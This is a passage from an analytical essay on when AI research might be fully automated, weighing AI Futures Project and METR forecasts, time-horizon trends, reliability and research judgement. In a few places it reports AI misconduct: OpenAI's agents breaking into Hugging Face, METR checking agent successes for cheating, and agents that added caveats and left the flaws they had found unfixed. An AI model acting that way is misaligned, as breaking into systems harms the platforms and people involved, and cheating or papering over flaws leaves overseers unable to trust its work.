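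The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also cut the length of task that he thought an Automated Coder must handle reliably from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

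These dates depended heavily on how the group extrapolated task lengths. The group's model has 33 parameters, one of which controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warned that changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

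In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that a company will have an Automated Coder when the speed-up reaches 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

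months needed = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If AI now makes coding only 1.2 times as fast, the date moves to about May 2029. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the date moves to early 2030. So a mistake about how fast the gain is growing could change the date more than a mistake about its present size. In the group's full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more tasks, which makes the date earlier.

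A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without the programmer. One reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up is a fair guide to how much is left. The objection still seems strong to the extent that the remaining human work, such as deciding what the software should do, is different in kind. Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 is a guess about when that work will stop mattering.

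All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered both figures by about ten points, partly to allow for unknown problems, which leaves a one-in-five chance that automating coding alone will take until after January 2035.

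Automating research takes more than automating coding. A comment on the same post, citing the project's website, gives December 2028 as Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, the group's closest equivalent to full automation of AI R&D. Like the group's other estimates, this one assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

These forecasts share people and evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Clark wrote one of them and co-wrote both Anthropic's essay and the paper by Chan and colleagues, which Pachocki also co-wrote. The AI Futures Project relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff and gives some weight to company researchers who say that automation is coming soon. The argument has to be judged on its premises rather than on how many people make it.

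### Is AI research easy to check?

Chan and colleagues expect AI R&D to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. An agent can change a program, run it and find out whether the change helped. Quick checking also helps training, since a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Progress in biology, by contrast, may depend on slower and more expensive real-world tests.

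Agents have improved quickly on work of this kind. Clark cites MLE-Bench, which tests agents on 75 automatically scored machine-learning competitions. The best result rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. After results like these, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in spring 2026 that he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028, from about 15%. However, he expected the strongest progress on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

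Some AI research is slow to check, though. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and an idea that works in a small experiment may fail at full scale. Pachocki also observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, progress on automatically scored tasks probably overstates progress on the rest of research. The premise is a good reason to expect AI R&D to be automated before biology, but a weaker reason to expect all of it to be automated soon.

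### Does progress come from small steps?

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Ideas that change the field, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. Pachocki similarly sees the new algorithms in the field's history largely as discoveries that researchers made while scaling up.

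Agents can already do much of this work, though in spring 2026 they were still well behind people on some of it. In PostTrainBench, an agent has to train a small AI model to do better on tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The models trained by the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%. Clark expected gaps like this to close, because on earlier benchmarks AI had often gone from early signs of success to high scores within a year.

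Both Clark and Anthropic quote Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Suppose this is literally how time divides in a research project, and that people still supply the ideas while AI does everything else ten times as fast as they would. The project would go about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could go no more than 100 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for their 1%. (Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.) Anthropic thinks a future with this division of work is likely. It would transform the field, but research would not be fully automated.

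Full automation requires AI either to supply creative ideas or to make progress without them. Clark thinks AI could make progress without them, because even fairly uncreative systems could improve themselves, only more slowly. But he also gives the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting automation in 2027, so he does not seem to think AI can do without it altogether. In May 2026 he wrote that AI had not yet shown such creativity in a major way, although some results in mathematics were suggestive, and AI has made a lot of progress in mathematics since then.

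### Is AI learning research judgement?

The argument depends most on the premise that AI will be able to choose which questions are worth asking. If it can run experiments but not choose the questions, the rest of the argument shows only that human researchers will become very productive. Anthropic acknowledges that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs could produce the ability to choose them.

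Anthropic's main evidence is a test built from sessions in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems. The company selected 129 moments when the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

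The improvement is encouraging for people who expect short timelines, though it amounts to only about 17 more wins. The 64% is easy to misread because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both figures apply to the newest model, it would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were of the weaker kind:

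0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.50, so q > 0.68

Here, q is the share of weaker decisions. The test also concerns the next step in an investigation whose goal a person had already chosen. Choosing the goal is harder to test because it may take months to learn whether a question was worth asking.

Some other evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research taste, though these tasks also had checkable answers. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes predicted better than people which research ideas would succeed. Such prediction is an important part of judgement, but it helps most when someone has already produced a good list of ideas.

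Anthropic also points out that AI systems once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, then became good at both, and argues that research taste may follow the same path. The pattern is real, but a list of skills AI has learned leaves out the ones it hasn't. Past progress is a reason to doubt that AI will never have research judgement, but it gives little help in predicting when it will.

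### Do companies have the means and the motive?

This premise has the strongest evidence. Chan and colleagues estimate that companies are investing a larger share of US GDP in AI than the government spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Automated R&D would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. Companies also have unmatched records of how AI researchers work, such as the sessions Anthropic used for its test. Clark adds that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised $500 million to automate AI research.

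Pachocki says OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but has not made that a priority because it considers self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. He believes working towards recursive self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier.

The same motive is a reason to discount companies' predictions, since predicting an early date can attract investors and recruits. But some of the people predicting early dates are also asking for limits on their own companies. Pachocki wants outside bodies to enforce safety standards, and Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is evidence that the forecasts aren't only advertising, but they could still be wrong.

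Companies may also choose to slow down. In July 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on whether people can monitor AI systems with confidence. But restricting one model does not necessarily slow research as a whole. When OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, its computing power for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but extra work on other models offset about 85% of the reduction.

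### Will the trend last long enough?

Even if every other premise holds, the date depends on how long AI keeps improving at its recent pace. Anthropic has not yet seen that pace slow, but many processes grow exponentially at first and then level off in an S-curve. On the standard S-curve, a process at a tenth of its eventual ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, which would be hard to distinguish from no slowdown. When the rate has fallen by half, the process is already at half its ceiling and only one doubling remains. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore good evidence that AI will be better next year, but weaker evidence for a forecast that needs several more doublings.

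Chan and colleagues argue that progress could depart from its current trend because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate after 2028. Companies will therefore need models to learn more from their own attempts. This already works in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but nobody knows how well it will work for skills such as choosing a research question.

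Chan and colleagues call their extrapolation to mid-2028 tentative, and it concerns projects that take a person several months. An AI that could finish such a project might still need someone to choose it. Chan and colleagues conclude that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", which could be true even if its probability is well below one half.

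## The case for a decade or longer

People who expect full automation to take ten years or more have two different reasons. Some think present methods will achieve it, but slowly, because the last part of the work is the hardest. Others think it requires a new idea because present methods will never be enough. If agents keep getting better at what they already do, people who expect slow progress should move their dates earlier, but those waiting for a new idea may see no reason to, because they think agents are improving at the wrong things.

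Definitions explain only part of the gap between these people and forecasters who expect automation soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, reports that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Why present methods might take a long time

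Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics who wrote the Asterisk essay with the *AI 2027* forecasters, first made the best-known case for slow progress in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think AI will transform the economy, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factory owners who only swapped steam engines for electric generators gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power to wherever a factory needed it, and to rearrange the work around an assembly line.

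That comparison is a weak guide to AI R&D, because a frontier AI company can reorganise its own research without waiting for new labour laws or for millions of customers to change their habits. Narayanan accepts that some form of recursive self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory. The reasons that apply to research are more specific, and he gave most of them in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

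One reason to expect a longer timeline is that agents have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but the second is of little use without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between the two, so the team measured consistency separately. It also measured whether agents cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell if they did a task correctly, and whether their failures are recoverable. Across models that three frontier companies released over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

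This is good evidence that test scores overstate how well agents can work alone, but it doesn't by itself imply a late date. If reliability is now 80% and keeps gaining five to ten points every two years, it would reach 100% in four to eight years. A forecast of a decade or more also has to assume that the last few points take longest.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is the best-known person to have predicted a decade. In October 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the remaining problems tractable but difficult, and discussed why self-driving cars had taken so long. Driverless cars must handle rare situations as well as the ordinary journeys that make for an impressive demonstration. Karpathy based his estimate on intuition. According to *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he drew on about 15 years of seeing how other people's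 predictions turned out, and said that if he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

Narayanan's next reason is that a job includes work besides the task AI automates. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing the code and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. The same calculation with Edison's 99% perspiration gave a limit of 100 times, so the possible speedup depends heavily on how much of research one counts as execution.

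In September 2026 Narayanan pointed out that companies where AI now writes nearly all the code release software moderately faster, and that it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects research to go the same way, with AI doing every task people understand well enough to specify, and people doing the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. Agents could then do almost 100% of the tasks on a list like Epoch AI's without research being fully automated. However, some of this work may be hard to hand over without being hard to do, and an agent that has followed a project from the start may not need anyone to specify the next task.

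Some of what researchers know is also tacit, meaning that they use it without having written it down. Narayanan mentions medicine and law, but AI researchers have tacit knowledge too, such as which surprising results are probably bugs. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) proposes paying people to let you record them at work, then training the next model on the recordings. This should help most with things people do many times a day, and less with choosing research questions. A company with 1,000 researchers who each choose two major questions a year would get only 2,000 examples a year, and might wait several more years to find out which choices were good. An agent practising on coding problems could make that many attempts in a day and have a computer mark them all.

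Finally, Narayanan expects checking to become the scarce work, including deciding what counts as a good result. Every gain in AI ability creates new things to test, in law or journalism for example, and he considers this work very resistant to automation. His rough guess is that half the papers at a machine-learning conference should be about evaluation.

Narayanan also thinks people *should* keep this work. He opposes automating peer review because it would give AI systems control over the direction of research. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that researchers could shift effort from AI that replaces people to AI that helps them. These may be good reasons to keep people involved, but they are not evidence that AI will need them. If people stay in the cycle by choice, the delay will last only as long as companies and governments keep making that choice.

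### How errors add up over a cycle

The argument from reliability is that errors compound across the stages of a research cycle. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each of six stages right 90% of the time completes about 53% of its cycles. At 99% per stage, it completes about 94%.

Even if 94% of its research cycles are sound, an agent is not very reliable when it works alone for long periods. If ten cycles build on each other, the chance that all ten are sound is about 55%. For a single cycle to be sound 99% of the time, each stage can fail only about once in 600 attempts.

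How long this takes depends on how quickly the failure rate falls. Suppose every tenfold cut takes the same amount of time, which is one precise version of the idea that the last steps take longest. Going from one failure in 10 to one in 600 requires a 60-fold cut, or about 1.8 tenfold cuts. If each tenfold cut takes three years, the total is a little over five years. If each takes six years, it is nearly eleven. So the need for very high reliability means a long wait only if reliability also improves slowly.

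People who expect short timelines have a good reply to the whole calculation, which is that agents can check a stage and repeat it. Let s be the chance that a stage goes right on the first attempt, and c the share of failures that an agent catches and responds to by trying again. Assume that it never rejects good work and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. A stage then ends well with probability

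s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

The table shows what this does for an agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time on the first attempt.

| Failures the agent catches | Chance that a stage ends well | Chance of a sound cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 53% |
| Half | 95% | 72% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 94% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its failures and retries them does about as well as one that makes a tenth as many mistakes, and it needs only about 10% more attempts. If checking works this well, there is no need to wait years for agents that rarely make mistakes.

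The reply fails where errors go unnoticed. Suppose an agent catches nine in ten failures at five of the stages, but chooses a worthwhile question only half the time and can't tell when it has chosen a bad one. Its chance of a sound cycle is about 47%, and better checking at the other five stages can't raise it above 50%. Adding more agents as reviewers may not help much if they are copies of the same model, because they are likely to miss the same errors. Repetition also works only if failure is partly luck, so it won't help an agent that always fails at a certain kind of analysis.

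An agent must also act on the errors it finds. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kapoor and Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, describes a trial in which agents reviewed their own work and raised many of the problems that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and left the problems unfixed, so those failures don't count towards c. The trial covered only two research questions, so it can't show how common this is. This may also be one of the easier faults to train away, because the agent has already identified the problem.

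### Whether people who expected slow progress have changed their dates

Karpathy's decade was his estimate of how long it would take for an agent to be like "an employee or an intern that you would hire" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By that measure, progress has been quick. Eleven months later OpenAI announced its automated research intern, though in November 2026 none of the models Epoch AI tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

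Karpathy's own opinion of agents changed even sooner. Wiblin recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that Karpathy called them "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on autoresearch, a system he had built in which an agent ran 700 experiments in two days to improve the training of a small language model. The agent found 20 improvements, which together made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. In May he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model gains its core knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

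Karpathy did not give a new date. He clearly thinks agents are now useful for AI research, but someone can believe that and still expect them to take years to replace researchers. The 20 improvements were also easy to check, by measuring whether each one shortened training.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed the emphasis of their argument more than its conclusion. In July Narayanan thought there was "still a very long way to go" before AI was humanlike, partly because it lacked creativity. In September he wrote that the limits on agents' creativity and judgement might soon be overcome, and based his argument instead on the work humans do between tasks. By November AI had solved some famous mathematical problems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) then expected AI to keep improving quickly, but saw "a growing chasm" between its performance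 on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat their research trials regularly with newer models.

The September argument is harder to refute than the one about creativity, because it doesn't depend on models staying weak at any particular skill. That also makes it less useful for forecasting, since it is hard to know in advance what evidence would show that people no longer do essential work between tasks. The repeated trials are a better test. If agents start answering open-ended research questions well enough to satisfy experts, one of the main reasons for expecting a long wait will be gone.

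In November 2026, AI researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). "Full automation" here probably means all work, not only research, so his date for research may be earlier. Even with that median, Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

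### Why research might need a new idea

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he dismissed the expectation that they will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He wants AI to have a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a particular action, so that it can plan by comparing the likely results of different actions. He expects to build such a model by training on video and other real-world data. According to Fortune (2026), he told an audience at Davos in January that training on text alone will never be enough.

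Agents already do long pieces of work without the kind of world model LeCun describes. One reason may be that an agent working on software doesn't need to predict whether a change will work, because it can make the change, run the program and undo it. That is much less practical when an experiment uses up a rare sample or a training run takes three months. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for laboratory science than for most of AI R&D. It also concerns human-level intelligence in general, which research done on computers may not require.

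François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, argues that the race to build larger models has blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence (The Decoder, *François Chollet on the end of scaling*). A model can do well on a test because it has seen many similar problems, and its score is then weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones, as research requires. At the end of 2025, Chollet wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", and called for new ways to measure how efficiently AI learns new skills.

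Many researchers had similar doubts before the recent progress. In a March 2025 survey by AAAI, an association for AI research, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The question was about AGI rather than research.

The PhD student in Field and colleagues' interviews made the argument that applies most directly to research: ideas that change a field are rare in the training data, and even experts can't reliably recognise them in advance. Each problem makes the other worse. Suppose one idea in 10,000 will change the field, and a judge, human or AI, classifies 99% of ideas correctly. Out of 10,000 ideas, the judge will probably pick the important one along with about 100 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of the ideas picked will change the field.

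The rarity of great ideas is a serious obstacle mainly when small experiments can't identify them. At the speed of Karpathy's autoresearch system, an agent could test all 101 ideas in about seven hours. But if each idea needed a three-month training run, testing them one after another would take 25 years.

Some great ideas may also be less exceptional than they look. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the transformer as an example in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Many researchers already knew about its central technique, attention, which helps a model pass information across a long text, when the transformer paper appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas. If so, AI that is good at combining known ideas might have found it too. But Douglas knows which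 combination worked, and researchers in 2015 would have had to find it among many that didn't.

### How long the wait for an idea could be

"We need a new idea" sounds like a refusal to give a date, but it can be turned into one. The time until full automation is the wait for the idea plus the time from the idea to a working system:

T = W + D

There is little evidence about either part. The transformer took about nine years to get from a research paper to agents that write most of Anthropic's code. The next idea might take less time, because companies now have far more money and computing power, or more if it needs new kinds of data or chips. Suppose D is four years. Suppose also that the hazard rate for finding the idea is constant, with a median wait of m years. The chance of full automation then reaches q after

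4 + m × log₂(1 / (1 − q)) years

| Median wait for the idea | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 years | 8 years | 17 years |
| 8 years | 5 years | 12 years | 31 years |
| 20 years | 7 years | 24 years | 70 years |

The 10% dates span only about two years, while the 90% dates span more than 50. Nobody has a good way to choose between the rows, so a forecaster who takes this view should give a very wide range. Full automation could still come soon on this view, since every row gives it a 10% chance within seven years. The table also assumes that someone will eventually find the idea. Anyone who doubts that should multiply the probabilities by the chance that full automation ever happens.

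The wait for the missing idea may already be over. LeCun thinks he knows what it is, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop it. If he is right, only D remains. In the middle row, a 20% chance that someone has already had the right idea would raise the chance of full automation within six years from 16% to 33%. LeCun has a financial interest in being right, as the frontier companies do with language models.

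AI could also help people look for the idea. If it doubled the rate at which researchers find such ideas, the median wait would fall from eight years to four. The 90% date would then come 13 years sooner. The 10% date would hardly move, because most of the five years before it goes into building the system.

### What the mathematical results change

In the autumn of 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions, in 88 hours. That result and many smaller ones changed Patel's mind. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

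Patel used to ask why models that know so much about so many fields never connect what they know to make discoveries. In July, Narayanan used a quip of Patel's to illustrate how far AI creativity lagged behind people's. Patel now thinks AI makes such connections in mathematics all the time. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Chollet's objection, that models mostly repeat what they have memorised, because nobody had written down solutions to the mathematical problems involved.

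The mathematical results are weaker evidence that AI can choose research questions. People had already posed these problems, and a proof can be checked. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mostly want to know which changes make a model better, so solving a long list of well-defined problems would be worth more to the companies than to mathematicians.

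One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that defining "better" is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several measures, including how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Text prediction is a natural measure for improving language models, but it could miss the value of an idea like LeCun's, which is meant for video and other data from the physical world. The video-game test is fairer because it doesn't favour one kind of system.

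Neither LeCun nor Chollet has clearly changed position. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference in the summer of 2026, LeCun still described language models as a detour and said machines could not yet do what a ten-year-old can. Both his remarks and Chollet's call for new measures came before the autumn results. In October, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeated Chollet's claim that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, but he made it in 2024.

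Video games may soon be a better test of their views than mathematics. Erdil, despite his median of 2040, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop. If it can do so after a few hours of play, as a person might, it will be much harder to argue that present methods can't learn new skills efficiently. If it needs millions of practice runs for each game, Chollet's objection will still hold.

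## Whether growing task lengths will reach whole research projects

Many forecasts of full automation within a few years depend on one trend, the growing length of the tasks AI can complete. METR tracks this with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. In late 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about a working week. At past rates of growth, it would reach a working month in 2027 or early 2028. Whether a model with a one-month time horizon could do a month of research is much less certain, because METR's tasks leave out much of what researchers do.

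### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first time professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people usually try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

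Agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff check suspicious successes for cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, the curve is

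ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how much each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

t = 2^(α/β)

A model with α = 2 and β = 0.5 has a time horizon of 2⁴, or 16 hours. The same curve gives it a 62% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 38% chance of completing a 32-hour one. METR calculates each model's time horizon this way and plots it against the model's release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so the exponential growth on the plot comes entirely from the data.

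A 16-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were also new to the projects, so 16 hours is what a new employee or a freelancer might need. Someone who knew the code well would probably be faster.

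### How fast the time horizon has grown

METR's original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. By August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days (roughly six months) for 2024 and 135 days (four and a half months) for 2025. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, an outside analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when The Information also gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

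| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The time horizon METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview was at the limit of what it could measure. The longest task in the set took 30 hours and few others were close to that length, so METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's time horizon might be about 40 hours, based on its scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks.

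METR's next set of tasks included much longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The working week in the table's last row comes from this set, where most of the human times are estimates, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rows above.

### When the trend would reach a month or a year

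If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for any target is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target / current time horizon)

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from the 16 hours of March 2026. Task lengths would reach a month in spring 2027 if they double every four months, or in early 2028 if they double every seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from the same starting point, which would take until mid-2028 or spring 2030.

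| Starting point | Working month: 4-month doubling | Working month: 7-month doubling | Working year: 4-month doubling | Working year: 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, March 2026 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, November 2026 | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1 hour at 80% success, February 2026 | Summer 2028 | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

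Starting from the newest figure moves the dates by only a few months. The dates may be slightly too late, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra in August.

Requiring 80% success makes more difference. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% time horizon of only one hour, which delays each date by about 15 months at the faster doubling time and more than two years at the slower one. Todd's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was six hours, which would grow to a working month in late 2027 at the faster doubling time.

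Even 80% is far below what full automation needs, and there is no good way to extend the calculation to 99%. If the curve that passes through 12 hours at 50% and one hour at 80% kept its shape, the 99% time horizon would be about ten seconds. That is hardly believable for a model that does hours of useful work, and it comes from extending a two-parameter curve well beyond the data. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% time horizon grew only from 25 minutes to an hour. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, and with two models and wide error bars, the difference could be chance.

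### How earlier extrapolations did

In 2025 a researcher told Field and colleagues that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away, in effect predicting them for spring 2027. GPT-5 had just come out with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, only 4.1 doublings short of 40 hours. Fifteen months later, METR reported a time horizon of about a working week, which meant 3.6 months per doubling, so the researcher's estimate was about half a year too late. The same target was much further off at 80% success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes, which left 6.6 doublings to reach 40 hours. At four months each, they would take until about October 2027.

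Other extrapolations have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought these numbers were much too low. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was little more than a quarter of that. A commenter on tdo's post noted that one projection from *AI 2027*, in which growth itself speeds up, gave an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6's was about one hour in February 2026. So far, assuming steady doubling at the recent rate has given better predictions than assuming either the older, slower rate or a rate that increases over time.

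These successes were in predicting scores on METR's tasks. The researcher in the interview wanted to know when AI could do a week of someone's actual work. How well the scores predict that depends on how well the tasks represent such work.

### Tasks that a program can mark

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, so that a program can mark the answers. Developers can train models on this kind of task. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), concedes that this makes it hard to build automatically marked tasks that don't overestimate performance on real work.

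Code can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. In March 2026, as part of METR's work on how benchmark success translates into real-world impact, Whitfill and colleagues found that many solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, were not good enough to merge into the project's main code (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Tests check whether a program does what it should on certain inputs, but maintainers also care whether they can understand the new code and build on it, as researchers do with each other's experiments.

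Counting only usable solutions could greatly shorten a model's time horizon. If 60% of passing solutions were good enough to use, regardless of task length, a model would have to pass 83% of the time for half of its attempts to be usable. That would cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to less than one hour. If fewer than half of passing solutions were usable, the model wouldn't reach 50% usable attempts at any task length.

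In its November update, METR tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. Still, the best designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and wanted much more work of this kind. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

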